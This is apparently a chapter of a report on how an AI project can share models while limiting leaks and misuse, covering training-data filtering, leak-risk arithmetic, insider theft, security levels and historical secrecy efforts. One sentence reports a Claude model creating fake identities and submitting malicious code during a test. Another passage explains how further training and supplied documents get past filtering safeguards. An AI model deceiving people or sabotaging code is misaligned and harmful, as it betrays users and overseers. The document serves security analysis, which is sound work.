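A project can share a complete copy of its model more safely if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing certain biology texts from the training data.

The researchers first had another model extract a list of keywords from about 24,000 papers on sensitive subjects. They then flagged any document that contained at least two of the keywords, which was 8 or 9 per cent of the documents. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In another version, used for the last part of the training, a small model checked each flagged document and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

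The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but just as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

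Those other safeguards fail sooner because they generally hide knowledge that is still in the weights. A model trained to refuse a question still has the answer, and a little more training can bring it out. Özcan and colleagues had described TAR, a method of making safeguards harder to remove, as promising. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against further training and damaged the model's ability to write.

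Filtering gives contributors nearly everything that open source does. They can read, run, copy and change the shared model, and send back improvements. But the project has to accept that anyone who has the model can try to teach it what was filtered out. The experiment tried this with 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, so a determined group could train on much more. The specialist data that OpenAI's team assembled to test gpt-oss would presumably help too.

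An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Combining filtering with a method that scrambles the model's internal response to harmful material helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

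The experiment was also small. Even the unfiltered model got only about half the questions right on a four-choice test, where guessing would get a quarter, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering would be even harder for dangerous skills that depend on useful ones. A model that can find and repair flaws in software can also find them for an attacker, and deleting a few documents couldn't remove the second ability. The same is true of the general reasoning that would make an AGI dangerous.

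A project that filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data has to train a second model if it wants that knowledge for its own defensive research. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by confining the knowledge to a removable part of a single model. When a training example is about a dangerous subject, they let it change only certain weights, and they later delete those weights from the version they share. The project can keep the full model in its closed core. The method depends on the dangerous knowledge staying in those weights. Any that spreads to other weights remains in the shared copy, and further training could make use of it.

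### What contributors can do

| Contribution | Remote access | Divided training | Copy without the dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No | Yes | Only for the shared version |
| Reporting wrong answers | Yes | Yes, if the network takes questions | Yes |
| Studying the model's internal workings | If the project runs the analysis | One stage at a time | Yes, for the shared version |
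| Fine-tuning | If the project approves | If the participants agree | Yes |
| Testing defences against the dangerous ability | Yes | Yes, if the network allows it | No |
| Finding out why a full-scale training run failed | Only from what the project reveals | Only within one stage | No, if the fault doesn't appear in the shared version |

A project could have most contributors work on a filtered copy of the model while a smaller number test the full model remotely. Defensive work requires the full model, because someone developing protection against an AI-designed pathogen needs to know what the AI can design.

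Most of the work that still needs full access is building the system. When a training run goes wrong, an engineer may have to examine the data, code and weights together, often without knowing in advance which is at fault. Working on improvements that appear only in large runs requires the same access, plus the chips, so remote contributors would miss out on some of the most valuable work.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking results independently without a copy. When a developer runs an outsider's analysis and returns the results, the outsider has to trust that the developer used the real model and didn't change the numbers. Secure hardware could provide some proof of this. Otherwise, someone outside the project needs to see the system itself.

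## How does the risk of a leak grow with the number of people?

Everyone who sees the system itself could leak it, deliberately or by accident. Suppose each of *N* people has the same chance *p* of leaking a secret in any year, and one person's leak doesn't make another's more likely. Each person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of at least one leak within *t* years is

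1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

Purely as an illustration, if each person independently has a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year is about 5 per cent with 50 people, 39 per cent with 500 and 99 per cent with 5,000.

The risk depends almost entirely on the product of *p*, *N* and *t*, so a project whose members are each a tenth as likely to leak can admit ten times as many people at the same risk. People who leave still know the secret, so *N* has to include them. A core of 500 people that replaces a fifth of its members every year will have shared the secret with 1,000 people after five years.

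### Ten parts instead of one

If the secret is split into ten parts, each known to a different 500 of the 5,000 people, the chance that at least one part leaks within a year is still 99 per cent. But each part has only a 39 per cent chance of leaking, so the chance that all ten leak is about 0.39¹⁰, or 0.01 per cent.

This advantage shrinks with time, because a part that has leaked stays leaked.

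| Time | Whole secret, 50 people | Whole secret, 5,000 people | All ten parts, 500 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9% | 99.3% | 0.009% |
| 2 years | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 years | 14% | Over 99.9% | 8.0% |
| 5 years | 22% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 10 years | 39% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

For the first three years, a secret divided among 5,000 people is safer than one that 50 people know in full. By the end of the fourth year, it is less safe.

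The figures in the last column also assume that nine parts are useless without the tenth. If a skilled rival could work from any seven parts and reinvent the other three, the chance of losing the secret in the first year would rise from 0.01 to 5 per cent, about the same as if 50 people each knew the whole secret. Some secrets can't be divided. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, say that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party.

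Leaks may also have a common cause. Somebody could break into a system that stores all ten parts, or a bitter dispute could lead many people to talk at once. If such an event had a 1 per cent chance each year, the risk of all ten parts leaking would rise more than a hundredfold.

A closed core's integrators would also see all ten parts. Twenty integrators with the same *p* as everyone else would together have a 2 per cent chance of leaking the whole secret in a year. That is over 200 times the risk from the other 5,000 people combined, so the project's safety would depend mostly on how many integrators it had and how well it chose them.

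The model may overstate the risk from accidental leaks, since nobody may ever combine ten parts that leak to ten different strangers. But a spy agency would try to obtain each part in turn. If it had an 80 per cent chance of recruiting somebody in each compartment, it would obtain all ten parts about 11 per cent of the time.

### What past secrets say about *p*

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from three real secrets that whistleblowers exposed. He wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could plausibly stay hidden.

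| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated the lowest *p* that fitted. His highest estimate is only a quarter of the illustrative 0.1 per cent. With 5,000 people, his lowest estimate gives a 2 per cent chance of a leak within a year, and his highest gives 71 per cent. That range is too wide for a project to plan around.

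Grimes's formula also differs from the simple one. He calculated the chance of at least one leak in a year, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and used it as the average number of leaks per year. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−φ*t*). Since φ can't exceed 1, the chance of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63 per cent, even with a million careless people. The two formulas nearly agree for small groups but diverge for large ones. For a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people, the chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent after 3.7 years under Grimes's formula and after 1.8 years under the simple one.

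A reader's comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), soon pointed out a different error. In Grimes's graphs, the chance that the secret had already come out fell as conspirators died. This is impossible, and the comment compared it to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size didn't change.

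Grimes's data are a bigger problem than the algebra. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which overstates how often people leak. Grimes also counted whole institutions rather than only the people who knew, which understates it. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the estimate of *p* should be 100 times higher. Tuskegee was hardly a secret in the usual sense, because the researchers published their work in medical journals.

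Hagen also points out that a leak often exposes nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the phone company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. An AI project can't count on a leak being ignored for lack of proof, because a rival who receives stolen code can run it to check that it is genuine. The rival would also keep quiet about having it, so a count of public scandals would miss the leaks that an AI project has most reason to fear.

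Even if large groups leak, small ones may not. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments like Grimes's can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. A closed core could try to stay that small, but an open community recruits all the time.

### A breach on the first day

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its ability to attack software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations had access. On the day of the announcement, members of a private online forum gained access to the model through a contractor's environment.

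One of the intruders worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks, reportedly without attacking anyone, before Bloomberg reported the access. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment. A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre Cal-CSIC, put the number of intruders at three and reported that Anthropic had revoked their access.

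*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, as saying the leak "was bound to happen." He estimates that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

The simple model supports him about the long run but not about how quickly a breach would happen. If 3,000 people had access and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a breach on the first day was under 1 per cent. One incident can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that an average *p* can be misleading. The forum's members were looking for unreleased models, and they needed only one weak point among dozens of organisations and their suppliers.

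The intruders could run Mythos, but there is no indication that they got its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. Anthropic couldn't have shut them out if its partners had downloaded copies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND counted one or possibly two leaks of models that were among the best of their day, and nobody could take those copies back.

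### Thieves with a pass

Employees can steal secrets using the access they already have. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said that in May 2022 he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google's records later helped to convict him, but they didn't stop the copying. The company discovered the full extent of the copying in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

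Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, left to start a company that Uber soon bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. He and Ding had both passed the company's hiring checks and had good reasons to see at least some of what they took. We can't estimate *p* from their cases, because court cases include only the thieves who were caught.

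The specialists who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about people. They feared spies who bribe or befriend employees, employees who mean no harm but say too much at a conference or a party, and former employees.

An open project can also be attacked by people who join it for that purpose. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to xz Utils, a small compression program that most Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was a volunteer with little time. Several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that he was slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way in that could have given its creator control of many servers.

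Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about a month later, before it had reached most systems. He had noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should.

xz Utils had no secrets to steal, so this was sabotage rather than a leak. But the same patience could get someone into a closed core, perhaps even as an integrator. The model treats each newcomer as an ordinary person who will probably never leak, whereas Jia Tan seems to have joined with the attack in mind. One such person matters more than thousands of ordinary members, and an open project can't tell how many it has.

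AI may make such campaigns easier, since a person no longer has to write two years of patches. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a Claude model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a July test.

### What each defence can do

Vetting lowers *p* by turning away people with obvious conflicts of interest or a record of dishonesty. It works less well on someone like Jia Tan, whose record was two years of good work, or on an honest employee who later falls out with the company.

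Logging records who opened or copied what. It can deter a thief who expects to be caught, and it lets the project see what it has lost. But it can stop a theft only if somebody notices the suspicious pattern of access in time.

Two-person authorisation means nobody can take a sensitive step alone. If the second person would refuse nine out of ten bad requests, the risk from that step falls to a tenth, as long as a would-be thief can't choose the approver. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it used two-person authorisation and limited how much data could leave the systems holding its model weights. Neither measure can stop an engineer from remembering an idea and sharing it outside the company.

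Compartments limit how many ideas each person knows. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on one new model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been told about the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented example to show how stricter compartments would work. One team has a recipe for training models cheaply, and Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how different data would affect the recipe's results.

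- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read.
- Under an informal need-to-know rule, the recipe team's leader gives her a summary instead.
- In a formal system, an authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques, and software logs the transfer and looks for unusual requests.
- In a stricter one, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.
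- In the strictest, she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, and two people hand over the answer on a physical device.

### Which security levels could an open community meet?

These arrangements are part of a scale of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024 for model weights and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended to ideas. Each of the first four levels should usually stop attacks of a certain strength, but RAND claims only that the fifth could plausibly stop the attacks it is meant for. RAND didn't assess open communities, but its requirements suggest which level an open community could reach if its contributors had to know the secret ideas.

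| Level | Attack it should stop | Some of what it requires | Could an open community meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Secure logins, encryption | Yes |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, security training, managed devices | Perhaps, if contributors let the project manage their devices |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Screening, formal compartments, no personal devices | Only by becoming a vetted membership |
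| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Two-person access, limits on travel and remote work | No |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's help | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site | No |

Level 2 is therefore about the limit for a community that anyone can join. RAND notes that its version of level 2 for weights doesn't cover insiders, one of the biggest risks at that level. Once thousands of contributors know a secret, they are all insiders, so the best security an open community could manage would give it little protection from its own members.

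Weights are easier to protect. From security level 3 upwards, RAND recommends that even authorised staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Remote contributors could work through a similar interface without joining the group that holds the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how small that group must be. Some insisted on cutting it to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

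Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an organisation could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. A project with a closed core could do the same, keeping its model away from most spies while thousands of people discussed its methods. It would have to accept that those methods would leak and that rivals with enough chips could use them to build their own model.

According to RAND, nobody could reach security level 5 for model weights in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for level 5. Experts disagree about what the top levels need. Some told RAND that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

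### Mistakes that fall between compartments

Compartments also make errors harder to find. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and the parts in any pair might interact badly. If each of the 5,000 people sees only one part, only the 20 integrators can look at two parts together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that level 5 would be particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict security had serious drawbacks, but disagreed about when the benefits outweighed them.

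Compartmentalization nearly caused a nuclear accident during the Manhattan Project. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enriching uranium without knowing what it was for. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, found that they planned to handle the enriched material in water as casually as they handled ordinary uranium. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that far less could start a dangerous reaction in water, which slows neutrons down. Feynman told the army that the plant's staff could not follow safety rules unless they understood how the material worked, and the army let him explain it to them.

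Segrè could spot the danger because he knew the physics and somebody had let him into the plant. Nobody had assigned Freund to inspect xz Utils. He was testing a different program when he noticed the half-second delay, and he could trace it to the compression code without asking permission because that code was open to everyone.

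## What happened when open research communities tried to hold back dangerous results?

Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and flu researchers have all tried to keep dangerous results from spreading while the research went on. They were used to publishing nearly everything, so they had to work out what to withhold, who could still see it and how to treat the people who discovered it.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

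Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled the Nazis, had worried about atomic bombs since the early 1930s. In January 1939 he learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics team in Paris. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had proposed that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately, and that they not publish if uranium emitted neutrons. The letter was vaguer. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard wrote that nobody had reached a definite conclusion and that a cable would follow if they did. For weeks no cable came. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, also wrote to Joliot that week and didn't mention secrecy.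 In March the French team reported that uranium emitted neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia University. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard and a fellow refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

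The plan to withhold results needed the agreement of nearly everyone who could do the experiments, and most agreed. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected the main British journals to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

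Joliot refused, for several reasons that Weart gives based partly on what members of the team remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. His team doubted that everybody would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They thought they might lose funding for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb, if a rival published first. They also thought that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, they had heard about an American news report on the Carnegie group's work and concluded that the secret was out, but that group had seen only delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

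The Americans then published too, so the pact lasted less than a month. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

### The physicists censor themselves

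When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying extra to young physicists, who would be giving up the publications they needed to build their reputations. The US government did nothing, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

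By then Fermi and Herbert Anderson were close to publishing their measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which determined whether a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. They had found that it absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually persuaded him. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The silence at Columbia left this mistake uncorrected, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Historians have argued about how much the German error mattered, because very pure carbon was also expensive.

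In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard got him to delay publication. But on 15 June, *Physical Review* printed a report on the first step of the same route by two Berkeley physicists who hadn't connected their work with fission.

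The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just become head of a small committee on uranium papers at the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary scheme in which authors would send their fission papers to his committee. The members would circulate the papers by post, release the harmless ones, and show the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit.

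The letters went out as France was falling to the German army. Editors and leading physicists agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

The censorship lasted for the rest of the war, although the government took over the research. Glenn Seaborg's team sent their findings on the discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review*, which published the details only after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021). APS News (2024) reproduces a letter of 5 March 1946 in which *Physical Review*'s editor, John Tate, forwarded a group of withheld papers for publication. By then it was public knowledge that atomic bombs worked.

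The committee hid measurements and methods, but it never had to hide the idea of a bomb, which was common knowledge in 1939, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens in *Nuclear Fission*.

### The missing papers

The censorship also left a gap in the journals, and Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had reason to notice it. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. This important discovery then disappeared from public view, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog. Flerov saw that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

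Sources differ on when Flerov wrote the letter and when the uranium papers disappeared. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb dates the letter to April 1942. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, dates it to the middle of that year and says Flerov could find no papers after autumn 1941. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR*, a Russian history from the institute where Flerov worked, say that open papers on uranium had disappeared by mid-1940, which matches the timing of Breit's censorship. They add that nobody is sure what happened to the originals of Flerov's letters.

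Flerov was right that there was a secret bomb project, but the journals' silence was weaker evidence than it looks now. Suppose he had initially put the chance of such a project at 5 per cent, and that the journals would go silent 90 per cent of the time with a project and 5 per cent of the time without one. The silence should then have raised his estimate to 49 per cent. But war can stop physicists publishing for other reasons. Soviet nuclear research had itself stopped, and its future leader, Igor Kurchatov, was protecting ships from magnetic mines. If the chance of silence without a bomb project was 50 per cent, Flerov's estimate should have risen only to 9 per cent.

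Flerov also told Stalin's government little that it couldn't have learned elsewhere. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to *David Holloway's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Moscow did nothing at first, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942. Shamberg says Flerov's letter wasn't decisive, and The New York Review of Books calls its separate effect unclear.

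The silence may have been more useful to Soviet intelligence than to scientists, who could only guess at what was missing. Shamberg reports that Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran the intelligence service's scientific department, also noticed the missing papers and asked his officers abroad to find out which research centres were working on uranium.

Breit's committee could have made the gap in published fission research less obvious by approving more of the harmless papers, though each would have revealed some information. A project that expects to need secrecy could also restrict access to its sensitive work before outsiders get used to reading about it.

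### Open discussion behind a fence

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a strict need-to-know rule. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of its laboratory at Los Alamos, argued that the scientists there couldn't design a bomb without talking to each other. Groves reluctantly let scientists with the right badge discuss work in other divisions and attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems. In return they accepted a guarded site in the New Mexico desert, censored mail and limits on travel.

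This helped when the original plan for a plutonium bomb failed. The laboratory's scientists had planned to use a gun design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would start to react too early. They had already been discussing a design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around it. People who had known only about the gun design would have taken longer to switch.

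It also helped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the new design and spied for the Soviet Union. According to The New York Review of Books, he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. In closed-core terms, Los Alamos had made many of its scientists integrators, and it took only one disloyal integrator to leak the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American approach.

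Even so, the Soviet scientists had to check everything, because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. They also needed uranium, reactors and factories. Holloway says that more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way by 1951, and that Soviet physicists could probably have built the bomb without spies, though more slowly.

### The codebreakers and the professors

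The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It had few academic competitors until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful new encryption methods. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the papers, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and some professors presented their students' work so that the universities would defend it in court if necessary.

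*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the government worried foreign states might adopt ciphers the NSA couldn't break, or discover weaknesses in the ones they already used. Published theory might also expose American codes, and some American equipment had been in use since shortly after the Second World War. But businesses increasingly needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

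The government already had some powers over secret knowledge. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) mentions a law against publishing information about diplomatic codes, and another that created a special category for data on making atomic weapons. Officials could also put secrecy orders on patents. In 1978 they put one on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. They withdrew the order within months, after a public outcry.

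The American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group in 1980 to find a compromise. It included the NSA's general counsel as well as mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't tell how much secrecy was needed. Its members had neither sought nor received the clearances required to see the evidence.

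In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send cryptography manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. Authors could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but they could also ignore the result. George Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

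By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found only two sensitive. It settled both cases with their authors. The scheme's apparent success came under easy conditions. The main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, had been in print since the 1970s. The field was also tiny, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the government had an agency that understood the work. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through, particularly as companies took more interest in cryptography.

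The voluntary reviews faded as the field grew. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software after the NSA objected. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, and no company or agency could do much to contain it after that.

Organisations that never published were better at keeping their results secret, at least for a while. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, found a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three academics at MIT independently found essentially the same method in 1977. In 1974 IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it about sixteen years later. Both groups were small and had never announced that they were working on the problem,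 so outsiders didn't know there was anything to look for.

### Bird flu with the details removed

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo submitted its paper to *Nature*.

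The US government had helped pay for both studies, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. On 20 December 2011 it announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The government would set up a way for people with a legitimate need, such as public health officials and vaccine researchers, to get the missing details. The board could only advise, so the cuts required the consent of the researchers and the journals. They were willing to consider making the cuts if the government created a workable system for sharing the omitted details.

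Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the details of the bird flu studies only with the people who needed them. Countries with outbreaks in poultry wanted to know which mutations to watch for, and some of them had supplied the virus samples that made the studies possible. Fouchier estimated that about 1,000 experts at more than 100 organisations would need the details, and he doubted that anything shared with more than ten people would stay secret. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the details in a given year, to use an illustrative rate, the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people within a year would be 63 per cent.

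Someone would also have had to choose who received the full results, check those people and decide what would happen if one of them disclosed the information. The World Health Organization brought 22 experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They concluded that such a system would be too difficult to set up quickly because of national and international complications, and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. American export and freedom of information rules made selective sharing even harder.

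The board looked at revised versions of the papers at the end of March. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died, a point many people had misunderstood from earlier reports. Members also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help people monitor the virus in birds. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing the main content of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in its 22 June issue.

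The details therefore stayed out of print for about four and a half months in one case and six in the other. The plan ended for two reasons. Some board members had come to think the papers were less dangerous or more useful than they first believed, and those who still wanted to cut the details had no practical way to give them to the right people.

A separate measure, a pause in experiments of this kind, lasted longer. Flu researchers announced it in January 2012 for 60 days and kept it going for a year. The pause did not require a list of approved readers, and any laboratory that broke it would eventually have had to explain where its results came from.

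### Why some of the attempts lasted longer

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, from June 1940 | Cryptography, from 1981 | Bird flu, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to cooperate | A few laboratories in several countries | American physicists and journal editors | A few dozen researchers | Two teams and two journals, then perhaps 1,000 readers |
| Agreement about the danger | Weak | Strong once France was falling | Strong at the NSA, weak among academics | Divided, and it changed |
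| Existing institutions | None for this purpose | A national research council and one dominant journal | An expert agency that read the papers | An advisory board, but no system for sharing secrets |
| Visibility of the gap | Low, because it was so short | High, because a whole subject disappeared | Low, because most papers appeared | Very high, because the government announced it |
| How long restraint lasted | Less than a month | Nearly six years | Some years, with few papers affected | Four and a half to six months |

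The two attempts to withhold fission research came only fourteen months apart and involved many of the same people and the same science. The war explains most of the difference in their outcomes. It convinced doubters like Lawrence that secrecy was necessary, and it had already stopped the British and French from publishing, so the Americans no longer needed anyone abroad to agree. Breit also offered authors a dated record of their work, but Szilard's attempt in 1939 had failed despite the same offer.

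A small number of participants helps only if all of them cooperate. Joliot's team was one of only two doing the crucial experiment in early 1939, and its refusal ended the pact. In the bird flu case, the authors and editors were few and fairly cooperative, but many people had legitimate reasons to read the research. An AGI project with a closed core could have the same problem if a dozen researchers agreed to withhold a result that a thousand contributors needed for their work.

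Even with the details removed, the bird flu papers would have revealed an unusual amount about what was missing. Anyone who read the news knew that a few mutations could make the virus spread between ferrets, and that Fouchier's method included passing it repeatedly from one ferret to another. A skilled virologist could have tried the same thing, so removing the details would mainly have slowed people with less skill.

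### How AI is different

Breit was asking physicists to give up credit for a few years. An AI company gives up very little by withholding a training method, since it wanted to keep the method from competitors anyway. Commercial rivalry therefore makes it easier to withhold papers, but harder to agree on restraint that costs money, such as not using a dangerous method or not selling the model it produced. AI companies could lose customers they already have, whereas Joliot was worried about funding for nuclear power that was still years away.

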